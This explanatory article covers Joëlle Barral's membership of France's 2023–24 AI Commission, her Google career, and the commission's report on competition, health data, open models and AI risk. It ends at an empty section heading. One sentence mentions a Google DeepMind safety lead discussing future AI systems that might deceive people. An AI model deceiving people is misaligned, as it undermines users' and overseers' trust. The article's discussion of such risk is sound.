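# Joëlle Barral on France's Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2023–2024

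## How the commission was appointed and how it worked

Joëlle Barral is a research director at Google who sat, from September 2023 to March 2024, on a fifteen-member body that the French government asked to propose a new national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). The body, which later took the name Commission de l'intelligence artificielle, published its final report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France* ("AI: our ambition for France"), in March 2024. Campaigners objected to the inclusion of technology-company employees. The public record of the commission's rules and working habits is patchy, which limits how much can be attributed to any single member.

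### From the 2018 strategy to the 2023 committee

President Emmanuel Macron launched France's AI strategy in 2018, after a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician who was then a member of parliament. The Cour des comptes (2025), the state's audit court, estimated that the first phase cost about €1.3 billion. It found gaps in how that money was tracked and a confusing mix of actors in charge of it, but credited the phase with organising French AI research through centres of excellence, computing facilities and help for startups.

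Generative AI produces text, images, sound or code on request. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a generative AI chatbot, in November 2022, more than four years after Villani's report. Anne Bouverot, one of the commission's two chairs, later told OPECST, parliament's office for assessing science and technology, that Villani's work had been excellent but that France now had to move faster and invest more. The transcript of that session, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), includes several details about the commission's work that are not in its report. Philippe Aghion, the other chair, put public investment in AI at about €3 billion over eight years, a period that must extend well beyond the auditors' first phase.

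Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne promised a committee on generative AI on 28 August 2023, at the Rencontre des Entrepreneurs de France, the yearly gathering of the employers' federation MEDEF. The event included a panel on AI, and Luc Julia and Arthur Mensch were among the speakers (MEDEF, *Revivez #LaREF23*, 2023). Borne appointed both men to the committee three weeks later, though their appearance at the event is weak evidence about how she chose them.

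### The fifteen members

Borne installed the committee on 19 September. Her office, the Hôtel de Matignon, announced the government's three aims in *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité de l’intelligence* (2023): train more people in AI in France, invest so that French innovation could establish itself internationally, and define rules for each sector to guard against abuses. The members had six months to make concrete proposals for adapting the national strategy.

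The table gives all fifteen with the government's own descriptions, in translation.

| Member | Government's description, September 2023 |
|---|---|
| Philippe Aghion (co-chair) | Economist specialising in innovation |
| Anne Bouverot (co-chair) | Chair of the board of the École normale supérieure |
| Gilles Babinet | President of the Conseil national du numérique (national digital council) |
| Joëlle Barral | Scientific director at Google |
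| Alexandra Bensamoun | Law professor, expert member of the culture ministry's copyright council |
| Nozha Boujemaa | Co-chair of the OECD's AI expert group, Digital Trust Officer at Decathlon |
| Bernard Charlès | Chief executive of Dassault Systèmes |
| Luc Julia | Expert in generative AI |
| Yann Le Cun | Vice-president and chief AI scientist at Meta, expert in generative AI |
| Arthur Mensch | Founder of Mistral |
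| Cédric O | Consultant, former secretary of state for digital affairs |
| Isabelle Ryl | Director of the Paris Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (PRAIRIE, INRIA) |
| Franca Salis-Madinier | National secretary of the union CFDT Cadres, responsible for Europe, digital matters, AI and whistle-blower protection |
| Martin Tisné | Co-founder of the OGP (Open Government Partnership) |
| Gaël Varoquaux | Computer science researcher |

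The descriptions of the members are uneven. Barral, Le Cun and Charlès are listed with a job and an employer, Julia with a field of expertise but no employer, and Cédric O as a consultant, with no clients named. The only information about selection in the announcement is that Borne had brought together people from culture, business, technology and research. It contains no selection criteria, call for candidates or mention of declarations of interest.

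The government also wrote there that France had to fight a "battle for sovereignty" by mastering these algorithms, and then named an employee of Google and an employee of Meta among its advisers. This looks odd. Aghion told parliament, while discussing investment, that several of the big names in AI are French, Le Cun among them, and that such people often go and work elsewhere. A government that wanted French specialists at the frontier of the field in 2023 would have had trouble avoiding employees of American companies altogether. That may partly explain why it appointed some, but hardly why it chose any particular one.

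In the announcement, Bouverot emphasised the variety of the members' experience, which was both French and international and covered technology, economics, culture and regulation. Aghion set out an economist's programme for the work ahead, before the committee had taken any evidence. It covered growth, jobs, inequality, social mobility and industrial policy, including how to close the gap with American and Chinese investment.

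### Name, mandate and rules

The commission's name changed after its launch. On launch day the Hôtel de Matignon called it the "comité de l'intelligence artificielle générative", as did the Ministère de la Culture (2023), which described it as an interministerial committee. A day later, Varoquaux (2023) announced his appointment in *Comité de l’intelligence artificielle*, using a name without "générative". By March 2024 "comité" had become "commission". The broader name suited the result better, since the members wrote about health data, schools and the civil service as well as chatbots.

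The main source for the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's mandate is the official English edition of its report, *AI* (2024), which summarises the task near the front and reprints the appointment letter at the back. The government wanted "operational, realistic and ambitious" proposals, based on a long-term and objective view, to "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution". This wording set the goal and left the members to decide how to reach it. If the report seems keen on investment and computing power, the mandate already leaned that way, regardless of who employed the members.

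The rules take up less than two pages. Members sat "in a personal capacity, for their expertise in artificial intelligence", and so did the rapporteurs, who researched and drafted for the commission without belonging to it. Barral therefore spoke for herself and not as a delegate of Google. The rule did not change members' salaries or shareholdings, and in those pages the commission described no procedure, such as recusal or declarations of interest, for discussions that involved a member's employer.

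The commission also claimed independence only from the state. It stated that it had chosen its own programme of work and had deliberated "independently of the executive and legislative powers", but it made no such promise about private companies. The later argument was about companies, though a French reader might well think independence from the government was the promise that mattered, since the government had picked the members.

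The fifteen members and fifteen rapporteurs met every week in plenary session, for what the commission called open, adversarial discussion. The members gave the report their "general approval", and the recommendations "represent a majority consensus". The second phrase is odd, because a consensus normally means that nobody objects strongly enough to block a text, while a majority means that some people were outvoted. The method pages have no vote counts and the contents page has no section for dissenting opinions, so a given recommendation may have had the support of all fifteen members or only eight. A member's name on the report is therefore evidence that they approved of it as a whole, but not of where they stood on particular issues such as competition policy or open models (AI models whose trained parameters anyone may download and run).

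The two general rapporteurs were Arno Amabile and Cyprien Canivenc. The other thirteen rapporteurs were Arnaud Mazier, Christophe Ravier, Eloy Dorado, Emilie-Pauline Gallié, Erwan Paitel, Louis Charles Viossat, Marc Auberger, Paul Jolie, Philippe Chantepie, Simon Bunel, Timothée Paris, Ulrich Tan and Vincent Montreuil. The composition page lists all thirty names without employers, so it does not show that Barral works for Google.

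Below the names, the commission printed a bar chart of "areas of expertise", but it is too broad to show who handled what. It has five fields, including sovereignty and competitiveness, and ethics, society and creative work. The bars run from 22 to 25 on a scale that stops at 30. If the bars count people among the thirty members and rapporteurs, which seems the natural reading, the average person had expertise in almost four of the five fields.

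### Six hundred hearings

By its own count, the commission held 600 hearings with AI experts and interested parties, received 200 unsolicited approaches from outside, met in 23 plenary sessions, ran a public consultation with 7,000 contributors and made 25 recommendations.

Bouverot told parliament that the commission met every Friday at the Collège de France, the Paris research institution where Aghion is a professor. That schedule is consistent with the figure of 23 plenaries. There were 25 Fridays between the commission's installation on 19 September 2023 and the delivery of its report on 13 March 2024, and a Christmas break would probably account for the other two.

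Six hundred hearings over the same 25 weeks comes to 24 a week, or nearly five every working day. The real pace was probably higher, since the last weeks must have gone largely on drafting. The Friday sessions could not have held them all, because each would have had to fit in 26. The fifteen members also could not all have attended every hearing. At an hour each, which is a guess, the hearings would have taken 24 hours a week, and most members had demanding jobs elsewhere.

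The total of 600 hearings is plausible if the commission divided the work. With one person at each hearing and an even split among all thirty members and rapporteurs, each would have held twenty, or less than one a week. If the rapporteurs did everything, each would have held forty, or between one and two a week. Rapporteurs usually do much of the interviewing in French government commissions, so they probably held most of these hearings, with members joining in on their own subjects. The commission published no breakdown, and the total alone doesn't show how many people Barral heard.

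The total is also somewhat uncertain. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission counted 600 hearings, whereas Bouverot told parliament of more than 600 people. The two counts would differ if an organisation sent more than one person to a session. At two people per session, her figure would mean roughly 300 hearings, or twelve a week, which would be much easier to manage.

The English edition of the report has no annex listing the people the commission heard, an omission that critics later took up. A few names came up in the parliamentary session that OPECST transcribed. Bouverot mentioned a hearing with the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, and an exchange with Villani. When a deputy asked about a hardware company that appears in the transcript as Lite-On, Aghion replied that the commission had heard its representatives. Bouverot also recounted what Mira Murati, then OpenAI's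 technical chief, had recently told her about the company's need for computing power, without saying whether this was part of the commission's work.

Only three or four of the six hundred people heard are known by name. Without the other names, no outsider can count how many worked for Google, its competitors, unions or groups worried about AI risk. Neither critics nor the commission can therefore use the record to show whether companies dominated the hearings.

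Besides holding hearings, the commission carried out a new study of a large sample of French firms from the national statistics institute, Insee, Aghion told parliament. With three or four years of hindsight, he said, firms that had adopted AI had on the whole created more jobs than they had cut, although employment fell in some occupations, such as administrative work. Bouverot said the commission regretted not having been able to deal better with AI's environmental impact, on which little data existed, and Aghion thought the subject probably needed its own report.

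### The Agora consultation

The wider public could take part through Agora, a free mobile app. The government announced its launch on 28 September 2023, nine days after Borne installed the committee. According to Service-Public.fr's *Agora, an app for direct dialog between citizens and government* (2023), ministers propose subjects, users give their opinions, and each consultation stays open for four weeks.

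About 7,000 people answered the consultation on AI, a good turnout by Agora's standards. An amendment to the 2026 budget, published on the Assemblée nationale's website, puts participation at 38,000 people across twelve consultations in 2024, or a little over 3,000 each if nobody took part twice. Its sponsors cited the figure as a criticism, since it was 0.07% of registered voters. A year earlier, in *Amendement n° II-CF885*, Molac, Froger and colleagues had proposed cutting all of the app's funding, arguing that it had never attracted an audience.

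It is much harder to establish what the government asked those 7,000 people and what they answered. On its method pages, the commission credited citizens with adding to the "timeliness, realism and pragmatism" of its recommendations, but it printed no questions or results there and gave no example of a proposal that changed because of their answers. There appears to be no separate published summary.

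Such summaries exist for other consultations. In the winter of 2025–26 a newer advisory body, the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique (CIANum), used Agora to ask the public about its priorities for digital technology and AI. The DITP (2026), the government department that works on reforming public services, published a summary that even lists the *départements* with the most participants. CIANum's *Digital Technology is a Collective Matter* reported 6,122 respondents and warned of a bias among them, since 45% were managers or senior professionals and only 0.4%, about 25 people, were manual workers. The respondents of 2023–24 may have been different, but they also chose to take part, through the same app and on a similar subject, so it would be rash to treat the 7,000 as a cross-section of France.

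### Delivery

The commission gave its report to President Macron on 13 March 2024, according to *Report proposed by the government's AI commission* (2024), a notice from SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre. This was six days before the deadline and after Borne had left office. The report makes 25 recommendations, seven of them priorities, on subjects including training, computing power, personal data and the global governance of AI. The commission put the cost at about €5 billion of public money a year for five years, about thirteen times the yearly rate Aghion gave for the previous eight years.

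## Joëlle Barral's work at Google and her part in the commission

Before Borne appointed her, Barral had worked mostly on medical technology and mostly in California. She entered École Polytechnique, the French engineering school, in 2001, according to the school's *Patrons*, and went on to do a doctorate in electrical engineering at Stanford University. The most detailed account of her career after Stanford is Stackforce's *Joëlle Barral*, an online profile with a first-person summary, probably copied from a page she wrote herself.

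### From medical imaging to AI research

At Stanford, Barral worked on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). She designed scanner coils, imaging sequences and corrections for patients' movements so that scanners could show fine detail in the skin and larynx. From 2011 to 2014 she worked at HeartVista, a Stanford spin-off, where she was the first employee and built the company's software for examining heart disease with MRI.

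She joined Google in April 2014, in a group that became Google Life Sciences and then Verily, Google's sister company under Alphabet. There she worked on Verb Surgical, a joint venture with Johnson & Johnson's Ethicon to develop surgical robots that used machine learning to support surgeons' judgement. Accounts of her role differ. RAISE Summit, a technology conference, wrote in a speaker biography that she "spearheaded" the venture. The PRAIRIE Institute, the Paris research centre that her fellow commission member Isabelle Ryl directed, described her in a longer biography as part of the team that started it. In the profile, she is an engineering manager who led the software team behind the robots, which fits better with the PRAIRIE account.

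Johnson & Johnson bought Verb in early 2020. Barral stayed at Verily as a software lead, then moved to Paris in April 2022 as an engineering director at Google Research. She had been in that job for about seventeen months when the commission began.

### Her titles and the change of post

The Hôtel de Matignon called her "directrice scientifique chez Google" (scientific director at Google). This was probably a loose description, since the profile lists her as Engineering Director, Google Research, on that date. The government's title sounds more purely scientific, and perhaps more senior, than the one she seems to have used herself.

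According to the profile, she became senior director of research and engineering at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, in November 2023, about two months after the commission began work. The only first-hand confirmation is from a press release of 15 February 2024, in which Google (2024) gave her title as "Directrice de la recherche en IA, Google DeepMind". This confirms that she held a DeepMind post nearly four weeks before the commission delivered its report, but only the profile gives the month she started. The profile is also the only evidence that she changed jobs during the commission, because "chez Google" could describe either post. It is probably right, as people seldom get the dates of their own recent jobs wrong.

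Barral's employer stayed the same in the ordinary sense, though her work may have changed more. The PRAIRIE Institute lists her responsibilities as theoretical and experimental research on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems), early-stage research on AI in the life sciences, and all of Google DeepMind's work in health care. Her researchers and engineers are spread across Europe and North America. World Health Summit's *Joëlle Barral* has nearly identical text, so the two pages count as one source, which she or Google presumably supplied. Neither page is dated or shows which of these responsibilities she already had in the winter of 2023–24.

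If she was already managing the frontier-model work by then, she was overseeing research on the kind of technology the commission was advising the government about. That would have made her a better-informed adviser, but also given her a closer professional interest in the outcome.

### Google's Paris hub, February 2024

On Thursday 15 February 2024, Google opened an AI hub in Paris for more than 300 of its researchers and engineers. Speaking for Google in the press release, Barral said that AI could help with the great challenges of the time, and that the hub would encourage dialogue and collaboration so that as many people as possible benefited. The commission, on which she sat in a personal capacity, regularly met on Fridays, so it was probably due to meet the next day.

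Her comment was typical of what executives say at office openings and did not mention the commission or its recommendations. It does show that she continued to represent Google in public while advising the state. The commission published no rule against this, and such a rule would have been hard to apply to people with full-time jobs elsewhere.

The economy minister, Le Maire (2024), also spoke at the opening, and in *Discours de Bruno Le Maire à l’occasion de l’ouverture du Hub* he called Joëlle Barral the first of France's assets in AI. He reminded Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that Arthur Mensch had started at Google before founding Mistral. He then said he fully intended to get Barral back one day, and for her to create her own company.

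Le Maire's remarks were partly a compliment to the host, but they also treated a Google director as French talent that the country might recover. Aghion took a similar view when he told parliament that French AI specialists often work elsewhere. Le Maire saw Barral mainly as a French scientist, and people who see her that way will read her appointment very differently from those who see her mainly as Google's employee. His view is only indirect evidence about the appointment, because Borne had made it five months earlier and he didn't mention the commission in the speech.

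Le Maire promised that France would "innovate before regulating". He and three other members of the government supplied quotations for Google's press release, and Google's chief executive was in the room with several ministers. Google evidently had ways of reaching the French government that did not depend on Barral's seat on the commission.

### Regulation, risk and Europe

Barral made her fullest remarks on policy after the commission had finished, in an interview with Google's company magazine, *FORWARD*. She was interviewed alongside Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE. The issue probably dates from late 2024, since the interviewer says the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, had entered into force a few months before.

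Barral said the law was already influencing "everything we do" and that Google had an internal programme to prepare its teams for the requirements on documentation, testing and monitoring. Unlike Barral, Bonefeld-Dahl attacked the Act. She said it had definitely not made European companies more competitive, and that complying would cost a firm of fifty people around €300,000. Barral wanted regulation that allowed the economic and social benefits of AI while addressing its risks and people's concerns. She thought this would matter particularly for the code of practice, which was meant as a stopgap until Europe had agreed technical standards for general-purpose models.

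She also favoured "a common layer of global governance" and was hopeful that countries could agree on it. She said the world would look different in a few decades if countries had a common framework than if each approached the matter separately. She did not say what the rules should contain or who should enforce them.

Barral said nothing specific about France, but she argued that Europe needed investment, infrastructure and training for workers. She said the United States spent more than twice as much per head on AI research and development as the EU. She also wanted people to be able to move easily between startups, large companies and universities, as she had done. She thought Europe had missed the technological transition of twenty years earlier but had the talent to catch up this time.

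Several of these themes, including training, computing power and global governance, also appear in the commission's report. This overlap isn't enough to show that Barral carried Google's priorities into the commission, or the commission's back to Google. She didn't mention the commission in the interview, and she answered as "we" and spoke of "our teams". Her list is also nearly identical to the one Matt Brittin, the president of Google's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, gave in the same issue of what Europe would need to benefit from AI: rules that allow innovation, investment in research, infrastructure and a skilled workforce. The interview is therefore good evidence of what Google wanted in late 2024, but rather poor evidence of what Barral herself had argued for a year earlier.

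She spoke briefly about risk. She said that more research would help people understand and manage the risks of AI, and that Google's AI principles kept it from deploying technology that would cause harm. She said the principles ruled out mass surveillance and weapons. Her remarks were about responsible use, and she did not discuss preventing catastrophic harm or loss of human control.

Ten pages later, Google had Anca Dragan, the director of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, cover that subject. She discussed very capable cyberweapons, help with bioterrorism and future systems that might be able to deceive people. The magazine's editors had a specialist for the topic, so it would be unfair to infer much from its absence in Barral's interview. Barral appears to have made no public statement on AI safety in this sense. The latest version of her Stackforce profile, from about spring 2026,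 describes her as "building AI responsibly to benefit humanity", which is too vague to show her view of these risks.

### Medicine and open models

Barral speaks most often, and in most detail, about medicine. At the scientific conference that preceded France's AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, she traced the history of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025), an account of the two-day conference by its host, Institut Polytechnique de Paris, describes her talk and other speakers' arguments about regulation and open models. It quotes two of Barral's former colleagues on the commission, Aghion and Le Cun, but includes no remark from her on regulation or open models. The host had 94 speakers to cover in a short article and may have left out anything she said about them.

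Three months later she discussed health care on Google DeepMind's podcast, in the episode *AI and the Future of Health with Joelle Barral* (2025). The episode's description mentions personalised treatment, wider access to care and the hope of bringing back "the joy of practicing medicine".

Barral's panel with the head of Doctolib, a French company that many patients use to book medical appointments, is more fully documented. The Dailymotion video, *From Patients To Experts, How AI Can Improve The Journey*, seems to date from mid-2025, because Barral refers to an event in Paris in early July as still to come. She again spoke for Google ("we profoundly believe"). The transcript is automatic and misspells her name, so its details need some caution.

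Barral said generative AI could give one oncologist the combined expertise of all oncologists. She also gave a more concrete example, Google's screening programme for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. She said the programme had reached 700,000 people, especially in India and Thailand, and that Google planned to reach six million over ten years.

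She also described AMIE, a research system that Google uses to study whether a language model can talk with patients as a doctor does. The researchers test it as medical schools test students, with actors playing the patients. Barral said the models did well at recalling medical knowledge and, more surprisingly, at showing empathy. She stressed that this work was separate from any product. In Google's public services, she said, "we're not here to provide a diagnosis", and a user who asked which medication to take should be told to see a doctor. The two positions are compatible as long as AMIE remains a research project, but she didn't say what would have to be true before Google used it outside research.

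Barral also made her clearest statement on open models at the panel. Google had recently released MedGemma, a medical model that developers can download and adapt, and she was enthusiastic about what they were building with it. She argued that people could fit such models to a particular region or disease, and that spreading the technology widely was the way to change health care around the world. This is an argument for openness, but about a specialised model that her employer had already released. It is not known whether she thinks companies should release their most powerful general models in the same way, or what she thought about this in 2023.

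### The limits of attribution

Barral appears to have made no public statement about the commission, including why she joined, which hearings she attended or what she thought of the result. The two chairs did most of the public talking. The prime minister's office quoted only them at the launch, and the Assemblée nationale names only them as witnesses at the parliamentary session on the report. Varoquaux announced his own appointment, so ordinary members were apparently free to say something. Barral's silence doesn't show whether her role was large or small, and she may simply have preferred to leave publicity to the chairs.

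The report doesn't show what Barral contributed either, because the commission attributed no passage, vote or dissent to an individual member. Its chapter on health care is the obvious place to look for her influence, since she had worked in medical technology for most of the previous two decades. Google was also interested in the field in France. On the day the hub opened, Pichai visited the Institut Curie, a cancer research centre, to explore possible cooperation. Barral later took part in that work. ActuIA's *New partnership between Institut Curie and Google* names her as a leader of the Google researchers sharing their experience with postdoctoral fellows at PSL University, which had received over $2 million from Google's philanthropic arm for research on women's cancers.

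Barral had relevant expertise and her employer had a stake, but neither fact shows that she shaped the chapter. Fifteen rapporteurs researched and drafted for the commission, and there would have been good reason to cover health care in a national AI strategy even if no member had worked in the field. Better evidence would be a draft with her comments, the minutes of a plenary session or a colleague's account of who argued for what, but none of these appears to be public.

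## What the report said about large technology companies and AI risk

Without drafts or minutes, the finished text is the best remaining evidence of whether the commission favoured Google. If Google had steered the commission, some of the 25 recommendations should reflect its interests, but this is a weak test. The commission could have agreed with Google because its members thought Google was right, or because its mandate already favoured the same policies. A recommendation that Google disliked might have been harsher in an earlier draft. Google may also care far more about one recommendation than about all the others, so counting agreements would be weak evidence of influence.

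Google does not appear to have published a response to the report, so its side of the comparison is based mostly on its conduct and on statements its executives made or signed on other occasions.

### Competition

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission was hardest on Google in its chapter on dominant positions. It listed Alphabet, Google's parent company, alongside Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft as giants that dominate most of the digital economy, and blamed slow competition policy in the United States and Europe for this. It said Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, which rent out computing power over the internet, took 80% of the growth in French spending on public cloud infrastructure and applications in 2021. The commission thought the three could hinder competition at every stage of the AI supply chain.

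The commission also warned that investments such as Google's and Amazon's in Anthropic and Microsoft's in OpenAI "could constitute a form of control" even where the investor had no formal power over the company.

The commission's first remedy was the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a European Union law that puts special duties on "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that other businesses need to reach customers. Gatekeepers must declare all their acquisitions, including small ones that regulators used to miss. The commission also expected the law to help against companies that tie products together or reuse personal data from one service in another. But legislators wrote the DMA for online platforms, and AI may not become a platform business, so the commission wanted them to add to it.

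The report said that, in the longer run, competition authorities should look at future market power as well as current market share, including how much of a market a company could come to hold and who else might enter. Google could then face trouble over an AI product with few users because of its cloud business and its money. There seems to be little in the chapter that Google would have liked, but the formal recommendation is milder: the authorities should monitor concentration and quickly adopt whatever rules they need to prevent abuse.

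France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined the same market a few months later. The summary of its June 2024 opinion, *Generative artificial intelligence*, places Alphabet and Microsoft at every level of the supply chain, and Amazon, Apple, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia at only some. The authority also described advantages Google has that the commission's competition chapter does not mention. Google designs its own AI chips, it has a huge stock of training data from YouTube, and it had agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit $60 million a year for more.

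The commission treated chips as a problem of one dominant supplier and so left out part of Google's strength. Because the chapter is only two pages long, this omission is weak evidence that the commission favoured Google. The two bodies' agreement about the cloud also means less than it seems, since the commission took its 80% figure from an opinion the authority published in 2023.

The AI commission and the Autorité de la concurrence differed on the remedy. The commission, which included a Google employee, went further than the regulator in asking for new rules. The Autorité looked for measures that needed no new legislation. It suggested, for example, that the European Commission consider naming companies that sell access to AI models through the cloud as gatekeepers.

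The passages most useful to Google are in the chapters on computing power and talent. The commission proposed a call for tenders, open to non-European suppliers, to build computing centres. It also proposed a tax credit for companies that rent computing power for AI research and development, provided the computing centre is in France, whoever owns it. It suggested that France might negotiate with one of the digital giants to host a centre. It also wrote that American companies' research laboratories in Paris had recruited young French people who later founded startups in France, which had helped the country's AI sector grow.

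The commission thought Europe was unlikely to master the whole technology in the medium term, and that France would lose by waiting for European tools. It also wanted to promote European products and buy more of them as they improved. Under such a policy, Google could expect new customers at first, and perhaps fewer later.

### Personal data and copyright

The commission's advice on health data aligned with Google's interests. Researchers often needed prior authorisation to access French health data, sometimes at three separate levels. The commission recommended abolishing these authorisations. It noted that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had largely replaced them with a duty on organisations to assess the risks themselves, but that France had kept some of its older procedures.

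The report also recommended that the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, answer requests faster and receive more resources. Its mandate would include innovation, and people with experience of research and innovation would join its board.

Google was developing medical AI and would clearly have had uses for easier access to health data, as would French hospitals, universities and startups. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission argued that slow access and heavy constraints risked favouring companies already in the market, and that the current system had suited the digital giants, which collect data from hundreds of millions of their own users. If that is right, the reform would help Google but might help its smaller rivals more. The complaint also did not originate with Google. The commission cited a December 2023 report on the reuse of health data, from a mission led by Jérôme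 Marchand-Arvier.

A 2019 EU directive lets AI developers train on copyrighted works if they obtained them lawfully and the owner hasn't opted out. Owners can't enforce these conditions without knowing which works a developer used, so the commission wanted developers to state publicly that they had trained on copyrighted material and to name a contact who could tell owners more. It backed the AI Act's disclosure rules and wanted broader labelling of AI-generated content than the act required.

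Google had recently done more or less what the recommended rules were meant to prevent. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, it had used content from press agencies and publishers to train its Gemini model without telling them or giving them an effective way to opt out.

The disclosure obligation was not severe. Developers could keep the details confidential and release them only on request to people with a legitimate interest, and the commission wanted the system to be as simple as possible for both sides. The EU was also going to impose most of the obligation regardless of what the commission advised.

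A related proposal would bring AI developers together with institutions that hold France's digitised heritage. The national audiovisual institute's archive alone holds nearly 48 petabytes, which the commission estimated to be a hundred times the size of Common Crawl, a widely used copy of part of the web. Any developer, including Google, could benefit from access to this data. But the commission feared that high prices would limit such data to a few rich companies, a concern illustrated by Google's deal with Reddit.

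### Open models

The commission firmly supported open models. It argued that outsiders can inspect them more easily, that companies can adapt them without training their own from scratch, and that new firms can enter the market more cheaply. It recommended public support for the open ecosystem and for independent testing. It also recommended legal certainty, so that volunteers who contribute to a model would not be liable for what a company later did with it.

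The report concluded that open models were not significantly riskier than closed ones. Citing a study by the research organisation RAND, it said that a model gives little more help with biological weapons than a search engine does. It accepted that open models cut the cost of producing disinformation by 70% and make it easier to create sexual images of people without their consent. But models with these abilities were already widely available online, so the report argued that restrictions would achieve nothing.

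That last argument works for the models of early 2024. It is much weaker for a later model with a dangerous new capability, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. The commission didn't address this case in the chapter.

Google had less to gain than its competitors from the commission's support for open models. The commission observed that a Google team had published the 2017 paper behind today's language models, but that neither Google nor OpenAI still released its models openly, whereas Meta and Mistral did so in part. This was slightly out of date when the report came out, since Google had released Gemma, a family of small downloadable models, in February 2024, though its most capable models remained closed. In its critique of the commission, *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France", below "the counter-report"), the campaign group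 Pause IA also links the support for openness to Meta and Mistral more than to Google.

### Fear of AI and machines that surpass people

The commission called the first part of its report "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". It said people should not be afraid of AI and that "Today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity". It compared current worries with the old belief that the speed of trains would blind their passengers, but conceded that railways did cause serious accidents. It also printed a survey in which 68% of French people wanted a pause in AI development.

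The report said that no AI could yet outdo people at every task, let alone threaten humanity as a whole. This was correct in March 2024, but most people who worry about extinction are worried about later systems. The report did not rule out a catastrophe from those. It called such prospects hypothetical and said they should not dominate policy, but it also said they did "call for vigilance", and so it wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems.

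In a separate chapter on later systems, the commission considered whether to prepare for an AI "that's smarter than us" and concluded yes. It expected machines to overtake people in more and more areas and thought the change would be gradual, though it offered little argument for that. It cited a 2024 paper by Google DeepMind researchers for its account of general AI.

The chapter ends by warning that manipulated information could weaken democracy, workers could find themselves out of place, and a few companies could absorb most of the wealth. It does not include loss of human control among these risks. The omission is strange, because anyone who expects machines to surpass people in "many, many areas" would seem to need a view on whether people could still control them.

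One of the counter-report's two specific objections to how the commission handled risk is that the report never mentions AI safety research, meaning research on preventing serious harm from AI, including loss of control. Taken literally, this is a little too strong, but it is fair about the commission's priorities. The commission called adversarial testing, in which independent teams try to make a system misbehave, very promising, and it mentioned research on making models forget information. However, neither passage is about keeping control of highly capable systems, and none of the 25 recommendations is for research on that problem. The recommendation on evaluation would get €15 million over five years, compared with €1 billion for computing power.

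The other objection, that a footnote cites the wrong document, is correct. The commission wrote that 60 experts and celebrities had signed a declaration in spring 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The footnote cites "Pause Giant AI Experiments", the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. But the wording comes from a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released on 30 May. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, so the commission's number was apparently wrong as well.

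The mistake matters because a reader who followed the commission's footnote would not have learned that some of the people building the technology had signed the statement. The statement called only for the risk to be a global priority, while the letter called for a pause. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* names the chief executives of three leading AI companies among the signatories, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The organisers verified signatures by email or personal contact, according to the release. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google.

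Google DeepMind's leaders therefore didn't share the report's attitude to extinction risk. Hassabis signed a statement that called reducing this risk "a global priority", while the commission called for vigilance. The two texts don't strictly contradict each other, since the report is about the systems of the day and the statement sets a priority for the future. Meta's position looks closer to the commission's. The announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* points out that executives from Google signed and none from Meta did, and IT Brew noted the absence of Yann Le Cun, who later joined the commission.

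None of this rules out Google's influence on the passage. Hassabis and Legg signed as individuals, and a company can employ people who fear extinction while its policy staff prefer light regulation. But anyone who attributes the passage to Google would have to explain why it departs from what the head of the company's AI laboratory had publicly endorsed.

### Evaluation and a World AI Organization

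To address risk, the commission proposed better testing and a new international body. Within France, it opposed giving all the work under the AI Act to one authority, such as a French "AI Safety Office". It argued that AI would affect every sector, so the regulators of medicine, finance and other fields each needed to develop their own skills, supported by shared testing facilities. It wanted auditors who were independent of suppliers, and it wrote that companies could not define the standards alone.

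The report proposed a World AI Organization with power to set binding standards. It would also assess the scientific evidence on AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. States and intergovernmental bodies would hold half the seats, and representatives of research, public-interest groups, companies and local territories would hold the rest. States would pay half the costs and non-state members the other half. A largely autonomous body would write the technical standards.

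The French Artificial Intelligence Commission proposed giving large AI companies an official place in the organisation that would regulate them, which Google could reasonably welcome. The Commission defended this as realistic, because private companies do so much of the research that states could not govern it alone. It also rejected the idea of AI companies having their own standard-setting association, as airlines do, because a few companies would have too much influence in it.

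Barral later supported the general idea of global governance but left open whether the rules should be binding, the question that matters most to a company.

### What France and the EU had done by 2026

France acted most clearly on evaluation. In January 2025 the government created INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security, by linking existing public bodies without setting up a new legal entity. This was consistent with the commission's dislike of a single powerful authority.

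The commission proposed founding a World AI Organization at the Paris summit of February 2025, but this did not happen. It also proposed an international fund for public-interest AI with about €500 million a year. Supporters used the summit to launch Current AI, a foundation with a similar purpose and $400 million in initial commitments. Its founder, Martin Tisné, was a member of the commission, so its link to the report is unusually direct.

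The EU's disclosure rules on training data began to apply to new general-purpose models in August 2025. They would have applied without the French commission, because negotiators had agreed on the AI Act before it reported. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, but not Google's, should count as gatekeepers under the DMA.

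It is less clear what became of the proposals on health data and the CNIL. The Cour des comptes describes the 2023–2025 phase of the national strategy as an effort to spread AI through the economy. The commission wanted that too, but the phase began before the commission delivered its report.

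## The dispute over technology-company employees on the commission

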